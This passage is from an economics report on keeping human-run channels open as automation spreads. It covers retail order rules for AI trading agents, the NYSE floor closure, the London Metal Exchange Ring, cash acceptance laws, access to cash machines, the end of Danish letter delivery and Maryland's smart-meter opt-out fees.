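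The SEC had a chance to clarify the matter but didn't. In May 2024 it opened proceedings on Cboe's proposal and asked whether the change would keep the benefits for genuine small investors (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BYX Exchange, Inc.; Order Instituting Proceedings*, 2024). It had received no comments on the proposal. That August, Cboe withdrew the matching proposal for EDGX before the SEC reached a decision (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Withdrawal*, 2024). When 24X wrote its rule two years later, it used the old wording.

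In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and several other Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about trading by agents. They asked who is liable, whether brokers keep their usual duties and whether similar agents might all sell at once, but not whether an agent's order is a retail order. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by mid-August.

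The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, seems more worried about holding technology back. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he warns against a regulator that is "too inclined to treat novelty as inherently suspect". If the SEC acts, it may well widen the retail category to include more agents. Neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokers, appears to have given a direct answer by late 2026.

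### What wholesalers will pay for an agent's order

The exchanges' definitions apply only to orders that brokers send to the exchanges' retail programmes. For the other 90%, the wholesaler decides what an order is worth. According to The Information, wholesalers may pay Robinhood less for agents' orders if agents react to news faster than people, because those orders will be harder to profit from, but they may pay more if the agents' strategies are easy to predict. In July, the agents were too new for anybody to tell which would happen.

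In the example of the 100 shares, the wholesaler had one cent a share to work with, the distance from the midpoint to the exchange's price. It gave 0.3 cents to the customer and 0.2 to the broker, and kept the other half. Suppose prices move against it by an average of 0.2 cents after a person's order and 0.6 cents after an agent's. It would then make 0.3 cents a share on the person's order and lose 0.1 cents a share on the agent's.

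| Cents per share | Person's order | Agent's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from midpoint to exchange price | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average loss from later price movement | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wholesaler's costs and profit | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Left for the customer and the broker | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the wholesaler can tell people's orders from agents' orders, people keep their 0.5 cents and agents get 0.1. If it can't, everyone gets the average. If one order in ten came from an agent, the average would be 0.46 cents, a drop few people would notice. If half did, it would be 0.3 cents, and people who trade by hand would be subsidising those who use agents.

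Robinhood's separate accounts make agents' orders easy to distinguish from people's, so they may end up protecting people who trade by hand, but only if customers with agents use them. Robinhood advertised the accounts as a replacement for "workarounds or unofficial APIs", which suggests that some customers were already connecting software unofficially. If wholesalers start to pay much less for orders from agent accounts, and the broker passes on the difference, customers will have a reason to go back to those methods and let their agents use the ordinary app. Agents would then be passing as people, as in the economic models, in a market with millions of customers.

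Agents may not be bad for the broker even if the payment is lower, since they may also trade more often. The extra trading could cost customers more than any change in the price of each trade, as in Taiwan.

### When the New York floor closed

A trading floor keeps people in the market by sending customers' orders to human brokers, who can talk to each other and to dealers before they trade. The best-known surviving floor belongs to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), but most NYSE trading is electronic. Brokers on the floor carry handheld computers, and the designated market makers, firms with a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares, rely heavily on algorithms.

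On 23 March 2020 the exchange closed the floor because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, uses the closure to test whether people on the floor made a difference or were only there for the television cameras.

Because the pandemic was disrupting every market at the time, they compared the change in NYSE-listed shares with the change in similar shares that weren't traded on a floor. If spreads had risen by five basis points on the NYSE and by three elsewhere, for example, they would attribute two of those points to the closure. Spreads rose more in the NYSE-listed shares, and so did pricing errors, which are temporary gaps between a share's trading price and its value as estimated from later prices.

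This comparison could still be misleading if the pandemic affected NYSE companies differently from those on Nasdaq, its fully electronic rival. Many banks and oil companies are listed on the NYSE, while Nasdaq has more technology companies. The reopening is a useful check because it happened in two steps and in calmer markets. A limited number of floor brokers returned on 26 May, and some market makers joined them on 17 June. Brogaard and colleagues used the differences between the two steps to work out what the floor had contributed. They conclude that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

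This study is some of the best evidence that human traders can still improve a mostly automated market. A broker who knows that a pension fund has more shares to sell can sound out possible buyers, and may be able to tell from a conversation how serious they are. Currency dealers still use the telephone for much the same reason. These skills help mainly with large or awkward orders, so the study isn't evidence that a small investor would get a better deal by having a person handle 100 shares.

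### Why another study finds the New York auction worse

In *Vestigial Tails?*, Hu and Murphy find that the NYSE's closing auction works worse than Nasdaq's. In a closing auction, an exchange collects orders to buy and sell a share at the end of the day and matches as many as it can at one price, which becomes the closing price. Index funds trade heavily in these auctions because they have to match that price.

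Nasdaq runs its closing auction by computer under the same rules for everyone. The NYSE lets human floor brokers enter certain orders until seconds before the close, after the deadline for most other traders. This privilege brings business to the floor, but it may also damage the auction, because everyone else has to decide how much to buy or sell from published figures that a late floor order can invalidate.

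The studies make different comparisons, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Brogaard and colleagues compare the NYSE with its floor open to the NYSE with its floor suddenly closed, while Hu and Murphy compare an auction built around a floor with one built without it. A sudden closure may do harm because the exchange's rules and its customers' habits depend on floor brokers. An exchange that designed its auction for software from the start wouldn't have that problem.

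Both results could therefore be right, and together they suggest a fairly narrow role for people. Human judgement adds something to the market, but giving human brokers a privileged place in the queue may take something away. If a human channel survives only because its members can act last, everyone outside it bears its costs.

### Futures pits and the London Metal Exchange

Most other trading floors have closed. In futures pits, traders stood in a ring and shouted or signalled their prices. The best-known example of a pit losing its business to screen trading is from the 1990s. At first, London's futures exchange, LIFFE, handled most trading in futures on German government bonds. A rival exchange in Frankfurt offered the same contract on screens, cut its fees and let traders connect from other countries. By the end of 1998, nearly all the trading had moved to Frankfurt.

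This looks like the kind of collapse Pagano's models predict, in which traders leave because others are leaving. But the screens were also cheaper and easier to reach, so the pit might have lost its traders even if market size hadn't mattered. LIFFE soon closed its pits.

In Chicago the decline was slower. CME Group, the largest American futures exchange, closed most of its futures pits in July 2015, when they handled only about 1% of its futures trading. Its options pits lasted longer because an options trade can combine several contracts, and it's easier to describe the whole package to a group of dealers than to match each part on a screen. CME closed the options pits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and announced in 2021 that most of them would stay shut. It kept the pit for options on short-term interest rates, which did the most business in complicated trades.

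The London Metal Exchange nearly abandoned its floor as well. Dealers there sit in a circle, known as the Ring, and trade each metal by voice in sessions of a few minutes. The exchange shut the Ring in March 2020 and proposed in January 2021 to make the closure permanent. Many businesses that trade physical metal objected. The Ring reopened that September and continued to set the midday "official" prices, which are used in metal contracts around the world, but the closing prices moved to the electronic system. The exchange also reserved the right to move the official prices if too little trading took place in the Ring.

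The Ring's supporters wanted to keep it because dealers who meet at a fixed time can arrange swaps between delivery dates that might never be matched on a screen. Metal traders deal in many dates, since a factory may need copper on a particular day. But like the New York floor, the Ring is run by professionals mainly for other professionals. Only a small group of member firms can deal there, and everyone else has to go through one of them.

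### Slowing the machines down

Some exchanges have tried to make speed matter less without excluding anyone. The American exchange IEX passes incoming orders through a long coil of cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that delay, IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders that follow the market, so a fast trader who has just seen a price change elsewhere arrives too late to trade against them at the old price.

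The delay is too short for people to react. Somebody watching a screen needs about a fifth of a second to respond to a change, more than 500 times as long as the delay. People benefit only if they use a type of order that the exchange's software reprices for them. An ordinary waiting order at a fixed price can still become outdated.

Speed bumps can also help one group of machines against another. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha delayed orders that accept a posted price by one to three milliseconds but exempted many of the orders that post one. Market makers could therefore withdraw their offers while a large order was on its way. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that this made market makers on Alpha more profitable and raised trading costs across the Canadian market. In another case of cream-skimming, the safer orders went to Alpha and the riskier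 ones went elsewhere.

Frequent batch auctions deal with the race more directly, and exchanges have used them. Taiwan's stock exchange matched its orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Cboe's European market runs optional auctions that last up to a tenth of a second, alongside its ordinary order book.

Even five seconds is too short for a person to read a company's announcement and decide what to do. The opening and closing auctions, which most large exchanges already hold, better suit a person who wants to trade on roughly equal terms with fast software. In an auction, that person can enter an order in advance and receive the same price as a high-frequency firm.

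### Which of these channels has its own price

A channel passes the test of independence only if it can produce a price itself, and few of these can.

| Channel | Who can use it | Where the price comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail order filled by a wholesaler | Customers of ordinary brokers | The exchanges' best prices, with a small improvement |
| Retail programme on an exchange | Customers of approved brokers | The same |
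| NYSE floor | Member firms and their clients | One market shared with electronic orders |
| London Metal Exchange's Ring | Member firms and their clients | Bids and offers by voice, from dealers who also watch screens |
| Speed bumps and batch auctions | Anyone | Orders from people and software together |

The retail channels are the least independent. A wholesaler promises a price at least as good as the exchanges', so it needs an exchange price to match or beat. If a regulator halts trading in a share, wholesalers have to stop too. Even if they didn't, their customers' orders contain too little information to show what the share is worth.

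The Ring comes closest to independence because its dealers can agree on a price by shouting. In normal times its prices closely follow the electronic market, since any dealer who ignored electronic prices would quickly lose money to somebody who didn't. But the dealers know the metal trade and each other, and their procedure needs no matching software, so they could plausibly keep setting prices for a while if electronic trading stopped.

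The features that make the Ring more independent also make it less useful to the public. It depends on a small group of well-informed professionals, and dealers need a wider spread to trade with them than with households. Retail orders are open to the public and get a good price, but that price comes from automated traders.

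## Cash acceptance laws and what they preserve

Wholesalers compete for orders that people place by hand because those orders are profitable. Shops have much less reason to compete for people who pay in cash, and several governments now require at least some shops to accept cash. These laws are the best-documented legal attempt to keep an older channel open after many customers have moved to an automated one.

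When a buyer pays cash, no program has to approve the payment and there is no card record to analyse, but the seller's software may still have set the price. Cash acceptance laws are therefore more useful as evidence of what a legal duty can preserve than as a way out of automated markets.

### Who still pays in cash

Each year the US Federal Reserve asks a sample of people to record everything they pay for over three days. *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026) reports that the average person made 47 payments a month in 2025, about six of them in cash. Cash fell from roughly a third of all payments in 2016 to 14% in 2025, when it made up about 20% of payments made in person.

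| Group (2025) | Cash payments a month | Share of the group's payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 2 | 6% |
| 25 to 54 | 5 | 10% |
| 55 and over | 10 | 19% |
| Household income under $100,000 | 7 | 17% |
| Household income over $100,000 | 5 | 9% |

In 2016, age and income made little difference to how often people used cash. Age now matters more than income in these averages, but averages can obscure people who depend on cash almost completely. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, 41% said they made no cash purchases in a typical week, while 30% of those with household incomes under $30,000 said they paid cash for all or almost all purchases.

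Australia has a similar group of heavy cash users. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Cash Use in Australia* (2026) reports that cash made up 15% of payments in 2025, up from 13% in 2022. About 7% of people, or 1.5 million adults, used cash for at least 80% of their transactions. Over 70% of these heavy users expected major difficulties if they could no longer withdraw cash, as did about a quarter of the people who rarely used it.

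Sweden has moved much further away from cash. The Swedish central bank's *Payments Report 2026* found that 5% of people paid cash for their latest purchase in a shop in 2025, down from 40% fifteen years earlier and 10% in 2023. EconoTimes' *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says* (2026) reports that cards overtook cash in euro area shops only in 2026, with 45% of payments against 44%.

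### What the refusal figures miss

About one in three Swedes who had wanted to pay cash in a shop told the Riksbank that the shop had refused it. In New Zealand, 19.5% of people said they had been unable to use cash at some point in the past three months because a seller didn't accept it, according to central bank figures in B2B News' *Cashless NZ retail* (2026).

Sweden's retail trade association, Svensk Handel, surveyed 300 retailers with physical shops in April 2026 and found that 85% accepted cash (*Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel*, 2026). The figures above therefore don't mean that a third of Swedish shops refuse it. If 15% of shops refuse cash, a person who tries to use it in three shops chosen at random has a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of being refused at least once. A fairly small share of cashless shops can therefore inconvenience a lot of people.

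Surveys of refusals can also understate the problem, because people stop trying to pay in cash. Somebody who has learned which cafés refuse cash, or who no longer carries any, has no refusals to report. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* (2024) found that the share of respondents reporting refusals rose from 37% in 2022 to half in 2023. The Riksbank suggested that this rise might have come from people spending banknotes they had saved after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The later figure of one in three may reflect fewer attempts to pay in cash rather than wider acceptance, since cash use halved between 2023 and 2025.

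Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the Australians in the survey used no cash during the week they recorded, but only 13% said they never used it. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *2023 cash use survey summary report* found that 57.2% of people used cash for everyday purposes, down from 95.8% in 2019. Yet in a statement carried by Retail NZ (2025), the bank said that over 80% of adults used cash sometimes and 8% relied on it. If shops stopped taking cash, the 8% figure is probably the best guide to how many people would suffer most, and the 80% figure is probably the best guide to how many would notice.

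Surveys may also miss some of the people who most need cash. The Riksbank's sample, for example, stops at age 84, and people without a fixed address are hard to reach with any survey.

### Why a shop stops taking cash

A shop that accepts cash has to count it, keep it safe, stock change and get the takings to a bank. Many of these costs stay the same whether ten customers a day pay in cash or a hundred. A shop that refuses cash saves these costs but loses the profit on sales to customers who go elsewhere.

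Suppose a shop sells 10 million kronor of goods a year and keeps 0.20 kronor of each krona as profit, whichever way people pay. Accepting cash costs a fixed 40,000 kronor a year. If *C* is the shop's annual cash sales and *s* is the share of those sales it would lose by refusing cash, then accepting cash pays when

0.20 × *s* × *C* > 40,000.

| Share of cash sales the shop would lose | Cash sales needed to justify accepting cash | As a share of all sales |
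| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 200,000 kronor | 2% |
| Half | 400,000 kronor | 4% |
| A quarter | 800,000 kronor | 8% |
| A tenth | 2,000,000 kronor | 20% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a shop might refuse cash even though many of its customers use it. The owner cares how many customers would leave without buying, and most who carry a card would use that instead. In the American diary, people who prefer cash made only 31% of in-person cash payments. The rest came from people who prefer to pay another way, so a shop that refused cash would probably keep most of those sales.

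The required share also depends on the shop's size. A supermarket with ten times the sales and the same fixed cost would need cash to make up only a tenth of the share in the table. Real supermarkets pay more than small shops to handle cash, but unless that cost rises in proportion to sales, they can afford to accept cash for longer.

### The Swedish forecast for 2023

Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2018) predicted when Swedish shops would stop taking cash by comparing the profit shops made on cash sales with the cost of handling the cash. They set out the approach in *Cashless Society* in 2017 and published the results in *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?* ("When will Swedish merchants stop accepting cash?"). They surveyed 750 retailers about their handling costs and projected the decline in cash use forward. They estimated that handling cash would cost shops more than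 they earned on cash sales once cash fell below about 7% of payments, which they expected to happen on 24 March 2023.

Jonas Hedman told Knowledge at Wharton that "cashless" meant shops would no longer generally accept banknotes, so people could not use them in practice even though the notes would still exist. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that 97% of retailers took cash at the time and that about half expected to stop by 2025.

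Cash use fell roughly as predicted. TechCentral reports Hedman's estimate that cash dropped from 18% of business payments to 8% in the five years to the end of 2022, very close to the break-even point. But 88% of retailers still took cash three months after the forecast date, the same share as a year before, according to Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2023). Svensk Handel found 85% in 2026, but with 300 retailers in the sample, a three-point difference could easily be chance.

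Smaller firms are less likely to take cash. In the Riksbank's 2025 survey of firms with fewer than 50 employees, 67% accepted it. This figure is lower partly because the survey included hairdressers, restaurants and online sales. Among the firms that accepted cash, it made up about 7% of customers' payments on average, so many were still taking it at the level where, in the model, it stops being worthwhile.

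One likely explanation is that the break-even point varies between shops, so an average of 7% can include many that still profit from accepting cash. Owners may also value benefits that the break-even calculation leaves out, such as a backup when the internet fails. In the same survey, 86% of firms said they could take payments without their normal internet connection, and cash was one of the two most common ways to do so.

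Swedish firms that stop accepting cash most often cite the security risk, followed by the time it takes to handle cash and difficulty depositing the day's takings. An owner who stops after a nearby robbery isn't responding to the gradual fall in cash use that the model projects. The model seems to describe the pressure on shops fairly well, but not when they act on it.

### What the laws require

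Cash is legal tender in many countries, which roughly means the law recognises it as a way to settle a debt, but shops can often still refuse it. The Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains that Swedish businesses generally have freedom of contract and can choose which payments to accept. The bank therefore advises them to tell customers in advance, for instance with a sign at the door. Cash acceptance laws remove some of that freedom.

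| Law | Start | Who must accept cash | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | October 2024, in its present form | Businesses that regularly sell to consumers from physical premises | Unstaffed premises, vending machines and large payments |
| Australia | 1 January 2026 | Grocery shops and petrol stations | Certain small businesses |
| New York State | 21 March 2026 | Food sellers, most shops and many consumer services | Online, telephone and mail sales, notes above $20, shops with a cash-to-card machine |
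| Sweden | 1 July 2026 | Food shops and chemists | Unstaffed checkouts, plus some other cases |
| EU proposal, Parliament committee's version | Not yet law | Most businesses in the euro area | Unstaffed sales, individual agreement, justified refusals |

Illinois has a cash acceptance law that takes effect in 2028. In Australia, the duty to accept cash met opposition within months. Johnson reports in *Reserve Bank of Australia report reveals a third of Aussies would face* that the Senate voted on whether to scrap it.

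Cash acceptance laws in Sweden and Australia cover necessities, while those in New York and Norway cover most places where people shop. The narrower laws cost businesses less. They also change less, because grocers were already the most willing to take cash. In a May 2024 survey, Svensk Handel found that 97% of Swedish grocers accepted it. The Swedish law can therefore hardly increase that share, but it can stop it from falling.

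New York's law has the most detailed exceptions. *Cash is Back* (Gleason and DeWitz, 2026) explains that a business may refuse cash if it has a machine on site that turns banknotes into a prepaid card. The machine can't charge a fee or require a deposit above $1, and the money on the card can't expire. While the machine is broken, the business must take cash.

This exception lets somebody without a bank account buy lunch, but it preserves much less than cash does, because the customer still pays by card and depends on the same networks as everyone else. The rule about broken machines may not help if the machine works but the card network fails.

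New York also forbids businesses to charge more for cash than for cashless payment. In Australia, surcharges on other payment methods have encouraged some people to use cash. About 20% of people who wanted to use cash said they did so to avoid these fees. The Reserve Bank of Australia removed its protection for surcharges on the main card networks from 1 October 2026 and expected the change to have a modest effect on cash use over time.

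The EU's rules are still under negotiation. The committee version, summarised in the European Parliament's *Legal tender of euro banknotes and coins* (2026), would ban "no cash" signs and similar blanket refusals. A business could still agree another form of payment with an individual customer. It could also refuse cash for a legitimate reason, such as a suspect banknote, but it would have to prove that the refusal was justified.

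On 9 November 2026 the head of the Eurogroup, the body of euro-area finance ministers, said talks between the Parliament and national governments were entering their final stage. The two sides were aiming for a deal by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026). Sweden would remain under its own law because it doesn't use the euro.

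### Sales without a staffed till

An AI agent can't hand over a banknote, so it buys online, where cash acceptance laws mostly don't apply. New York exempts internet sales unless the customer pays in person at the business's premises. The Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* describes a Swedish duty to accept cash that covers only physical points of sale with staffed checkouts. Even before agents make many purchases, 37% of Americans' payments are remote, and 80% of Swedes shop online in a given month.

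A cash law protects people's access to the shops that still exist. A bookshop that closes its last branch and sells only through its website hasn't broken any duty to accept cash. If it later redesigned the website for customers' agents and made it awkward for people to use, it still wouldn't be breaking that duty, so the law wouldn't help customers who wanted to keep buying without an agent.

The exception for unstaffed sales is more of a problem for people who shop in person. Kiosks, ticket machines and shops without staff often automate a human service, and the exception lets a business stop accepting cash when it removes the employee. If accepting cash is expensive, the exception gives a shop another reason to replace its staffed tills. The exception exists because a machine that takes banknotes needs mechanical parts and protection against theft.

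The European Parliament's committee tried to limit the exception for unstaffed points of sale by requiring it to take account of people's access to essential services. The European consumer organisation BEUC regrets that there is any exception. BEUC's *CASH* supports the committee's limit if lawmakers keep the exception, and gives transport tickets as an example of what the limit should protect.

 

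### Enforcement and effects

A low number of fines under a cash law could mean that nearly all retailers comply or that inspectors rarely check. Researchers would need counts of inspections and complaints to tell which.

New York's Attorney General encourages customers to report violations. The maximum penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Enforcement that relies on complaints works best when customers know their rights and think a complaint is worth the trouble, but someone who can't pay cash for a $4 coffee may simply leave. BEUC wants EU consumers to be able to seek redress together when a company repeatedly refuses cash across many stores, which would make small individual losses worth pursuing.

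No published study seems to have measured whether a cash acceptance law changed how many shops take cash or how many people use it. Comparing countries is a poor substitute. Norwegian consumers had a legal right to pay in cash even before the 2024 changes, yet the Riksbank reports that only 2% of them used cash for their latest shop purchase, compared with 5% in Sweden. A legal right evidently doesn't guarantee much use, but use might have been even lower without it.

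Simple before-and-after comparisons could mislead too. The European Central Bank (2026) found that 92% of euro-area businesses with physical premises accepted cash in 2026, up from 90% in 2024, although the EU regulation had not yet passed. If it had taken effect in 2025, supporters might have credited it with the rise. Acceptance also differs widely between countries. Il Foglio's *The ECB survey confirms the dominance of cash* (2026) puts it at 99% in Italy and Greece but 76% in Cyprus.

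Sweden offers a better test, because researchers could compare food shops and chemists with shops that the law doesn't cover. But almost all grocers already accepted cash before the law, so an effect might appear only after several years, as shops outside the law stopped taking cash. Australia has a good survey from just before its law began, but the October 2026 change to card surcharges will make later shifts in cash use harder to interpret.

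### The case against making shops take cash

Businesses object first to the cost of accepting cash. B2B News cites research by Boston Consulting Group that put the full cost of cash for New Zealand businesses at 3.6% per transaction, compared with 2.1% for cards used in a shop. Mastercard commissioned that research, so the gap may be exaggerated. In Sweden, one in three small firms couldn't say what their payments cost.

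If the New Zealand gap is accurate, a café with $70,000 of cash sales a year would save $1,050 a year by refusing cash, provided all its cash customers switched to cards. That is about New York's maximum fine for a first violation, so a café that expected to be fined less than once a year might decide to break the law.

Supporters reply that accepting cards costs money too. New Zealand businesses pay about NZ$1 billion a year to accept Visa and Mastercard, and small retailers have little power to negotiate. A shop that can still take cash has an alternative, though a weak one if most customers no longer carry any. The cost of handling cash is also easier to bear for a supermarket, which can spread the fixed part over many sales, than for a food truck with one employee. This is a reason to exempt very small businesses, as Australia does for some of them.

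A second objection is that a shop should be free to choose its terms. This is persuasive when customers can easily go to another shop, but weaker for food and medicine, especially in a town with one chemist. A 2015 ruling by Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court had already limited the principle in public healthcare by requiring that patients be able to pay their charges in cash.

The objection about crime is harder to answer because it covers two different problems. One is robbery, and a legal duty to keep cash on the premises exposes staff to a risk they didn't choose. A surf club in Auckland stopped taking cash in 2025 for this reason. More frequent collections would leave less money in the till, but somebody has to provide and pay for them.

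The Riksbank recommends a limit of 10,000 kronor on cash purchases in shops, but it also supports requiring food shops and chemists to accept cash. The two policies are compatible because money laundering mostly involves larger sums, while everyday cash payments are small. In the United States, five out of six are for less than $25.

Giving everyone a free basic payment card might be cheaper than making every shop handle cash. The card would help many people without bank accounts, but it would do less for people who use cash to budget or protect their privacy. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that some victims of abuse also rely on cash for financial safety. And the card wouldn't work when the card system fails.

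On balance, the case for requiring businesses to accept cash is strongest for those that sell necessities and fairly weak for a café with several competitors nearby. New York's broader law may still be easier for customers to understand, since they don't have to work out which shops it covers.

### Banks, cash machines and the day's takings

A shop can obey a cash acceptance law and still serve nobody in cash if its customers have nowhere to withdraw it. The shop also needs coins for change and somewhere to deposit its takings. Banks have reason to cut back these services as fewer people use cash, because the fixed costs are spread over fewer users.

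Access to cash in Sweden became less reliable in 2025 after Bankomat, a company owned by the banks, took over cash deliveries to its machines. Loomis had until then been the only firm that did this work. Between May and September, up to 30% of Bankomat's cash and deposit machines were out of service at times, and some counties had only one or a few working cash machines.

The banks nevertheless met their legal target throughout. The target allows no more than 0.3% of the population to live over 25 kilometres from a withdrawal point, and banks can count the tills at ICA, a supermarket chain. The Riksbank reports that ICA shops made up almost 41% of the counted withdrawal points in December 2025. Only customers of two banks could withdraw money there, and only when the shop thought it had enough cash in the till.

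The target also doesn't account for capacity. Banks could remove 838 cash machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply, because a few machines are enough to put a whole city within 25 kilometres of one. In a crisis, hundreds of thousands of people might then have to share the few that remain. Four northern counties contain 80% of the people whom the target leaves out.

Depositing money can be even harder. The deposit machines that counted towards the banks' duty to businesses accepted only about 500 to 1,000 kronor a day and took no coins. At the higher limit, a shop that took 5,000 kronor in cash in one day would need five days to deposit it. The shop would have to keep the rest on the premises, which increases the security risk that already leads firms to give up cash.

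The 2026 law deals with part of this. Banks must now provide services to handle businesses' change and takings, and give consumers enough places across the country to deposit cash. The Riksbank also wants stricter rules on withdrawal points, counting a place only if it has reasonable opening hours, holds enough cash and is not limited to customers of particular banks.

More than two-thirds of Australian merchants that take cash reported problems with it, such as running out of change or struggling to find somewhere to deposit their takings. The four largest Australian banks have promised not to close regional branches until at least mid-2027. New Zealand's central bank said in 2025 that it was becoming too hard for people to withdraw, deposit and change cash as branches closed.

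## Offline services, their price, and the legal right to a person

Cash is one of several older services that businesses and governments are giving up. People who avoid software may also need a place to post letters, a counter where they can ask questions, or a telephone line that a person answers. All of these services are subject to the fixed-cost spiral, in which each customer who leaves increases the share of the fixed costs that the remaining customers must cover.

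Most of these offline services lost their users to websites and automated telephone menus, long before AI agents could shop. Their history is therefore indirect evidence about markets full of agents, but good evidence of how companies and governments treat the minority that keeps using them, and of what that minority pays.

### Letters, bank branches and cheques

Denmark's postal service dates from 1624 and carried nearly 1.5 billion letters a year at its peak, according to Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025). *Denmark's postal reform*, an article by the UN postal agency (UPU), gives totals of 196 million letters in 2020, 147 million in 2023 and about 90 million in 2025. The decline sped up from about 9% a year before 2023 to about 22% a year afterwards.

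In 2023 the Danish state paid PostNord, the national operator, an estimated 150 million kroner, or about one krone per letter, to cover the cost of serving the whole country. PostNord told the government that letters were no longer sustainable, and parliament ended most of the company's duty to deliver them from January 2024. PostNord (2025) then announced that it would concentrate on parcels, and it delivered its last letter on 30 December 2025.

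Danes can still send letters through DAO, a company that also delivers newspapers, magazines and parcels. Peter Hilmer Fuglsang-Damgaard, an official at the Danish transport ministry, told the UPU that DAO covers the whole country, that complaints have remained stable and that the state now pays less in compensation. Prices have gone up, though they are the same everywhere. The ministry has an interest in presenting its reform as a success, but the letter service has clearly continued without the organisation that ran it for four centuries.

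DAO's vans are on the road anyway, so a letter has to cover only the cost of the extra work it causes, whereas the service in the simple fixed-cost example had to cover all of its own costs. A human-run service can last much longer as a by-product of something profitable than it could alone. But it also loses independence, since Danish letters now rely on a parcel business that depends heavily on people shopping online.

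The state also kept protections for customers who might otherwise lose service. It pays DAO to deliver to blind and visually impaired people, and it has a fund for thinly populated islands. The transport minister can appoint an operator if coverage fails.

The change still went badly for some of the people who most needed letters, because nobody wrote to tell them where to find the alternative. About 249,000 Danes were exempt from the government's digital mailbox and received official post on paper. Two weeks before the switch, Ældre Sagen, a charity for older people, complained to the minister in *Hjælp til de mennesker, som er fritaget for digital post* (2025) that the authorities had explained the new arrangements only on a website. The transport authority had declined the charity's request to send these people something on paper. DAO and PostNord couldn't write to them either, because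 private companies have no access to the list of exempt people.

The number of bank branches in Spain has also fallen quickly, from about 46,000 in 2008 to fewer than 18,000 by the end of 2023, according to Bank of Spain figures. Many municipalities have no branch, according to the preamble to a Spanish law on customer service, BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025).

Paper cheques are also in decline in the United States. Their number fell from more than 40 billion in 2000 to about 11 billion in 2021, according to Federal Reserve studies, and the federal government stopped issuing most of its own at the end of September 2025.

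Laws have abolished some paper forms. According to Life in Denmark's *Mandatory self-service*, a Dane who needs a new health insurance card must apply online, and the authorities reject any other application unless the person qualifies for an alternative.

### What a closed branch does to nearby firms

Banks tend to close branches where business is already poor, so a town that declines after losing its branch might have declined anyway. A fall in the number of branches therefore isn't enough by itself to show that anyone is worse off.

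Hoai-Luu Nguyen avoided this problem in *Are Credit Markets Still Local?* (2019). When two large American banks merge, they often end up with two branches in the same neighbourhood and close one. The banks merge for national reasons unrelated to that neighbourhood, so Nguyen compared neighbourhoods where both merging banks had a branch with others in the same county where two large banks had branches but didn't merge.

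After a bank branch closed, new lending to small businesses in the neighbourhood fell by about $453,000 a year, roughly 10% of the original $4.7 million. Lending stayed lower for up to six years. The effect faded within about six miles of the branch.

These neighbourhoods usually had other banks, so the firms could seek loans elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that staff at the closed branch knew things about local businesses that weren't in the firms' accounts, and a new lender had to learn them. Human brokers on the New York floor seem to have the same kind of advantage.

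The closures happened in the 2000s, before banking apps and before lenders had today's data on small firms. Software may since have replaced some of what branch staff knew. But the study convincingly measured the harm to customers who lost a human service while alternatives still existed, which very few studies of offline services do.

### Paper bills and online-only offers

Staying offline often costs more, even where offline service is still available. Some companies charge for paper bills, and others keep their best savings rates or tariffs for customers who sign up online.

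A surcharge for paper bills and a discount for electronic ones can have identical effects. A telephone company might charge $50 a month plus $2 for a paper bill. If it instead charges $52 and takes off $2 for customers who accept electronic bills, everyone pays the same as before. New York State forbids the surcharge but allows the discount. A ban on surcharges alone therefore does little for people who want paper, although customers may resent a missed discount less than a fee.

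Companies rarely publish the costs behind these differences, so it's hard to tell whether the extra $2 covers printing and postage or is just meant to move people online. American electricity regulators do publish them, because they have to approve what a company charges people who refuse a smart meter.

### The price of refusing a smart meter in Maryland

A smart meter measures electricity use and sends the readings to the electricity company by radio. Customers who refuse one keep an older meter, which the company has to read separately. In February 2014 Maryland's regulator set the price of refusing at $75 up front plus a monthly fee for customers of four companies. Associated Press (2014) reported monthly fees of $11 at Baltimore Gas and Electric, $14 at Pepco and $17 at the other two. These fees were substantially lower than the companies had proposed.

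The regulator thought that customers who refused should pay the costs they caused. Many of these costs, such as keeping a second set of computer systems, hardly change with the number of refusals, so the fee depended on a guess about how many people would share them. The regulator assumed that 1% of customers would refuse.

The guess was wrong. Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order No. 87264* (2015) records that about 4.1% of BGE's customers were on the opt-out scheme by November 2015. BGE had worked out what the monthly fee would need to be at different levels:

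| Share of customers opting out | Monthly fee needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | $14.39 |
| 3% | $4.96 |
| 4% | $4.26 |

If all the costs behind the monthly fee had been fixed, four times as many customers would have brought it down to $3.60. The estimate of $4.26 is not far above that, so most of the costs were fixed. The regulator's figures show the spiral from the economic models in reverse, with more customers leading to a lower fee.

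The commission halved the monthly fee to $5.50 from January 2016. That corresponds to an opt-out rate of 2.6% to 2.9%, because BGE expected the number of opt-outs to fall. The state's consumer advocate had asked for $3.51, while the commission's staff had advised waiting. Until July 2015, the scheme had cost $7.16 million and brought in $6.05 million.

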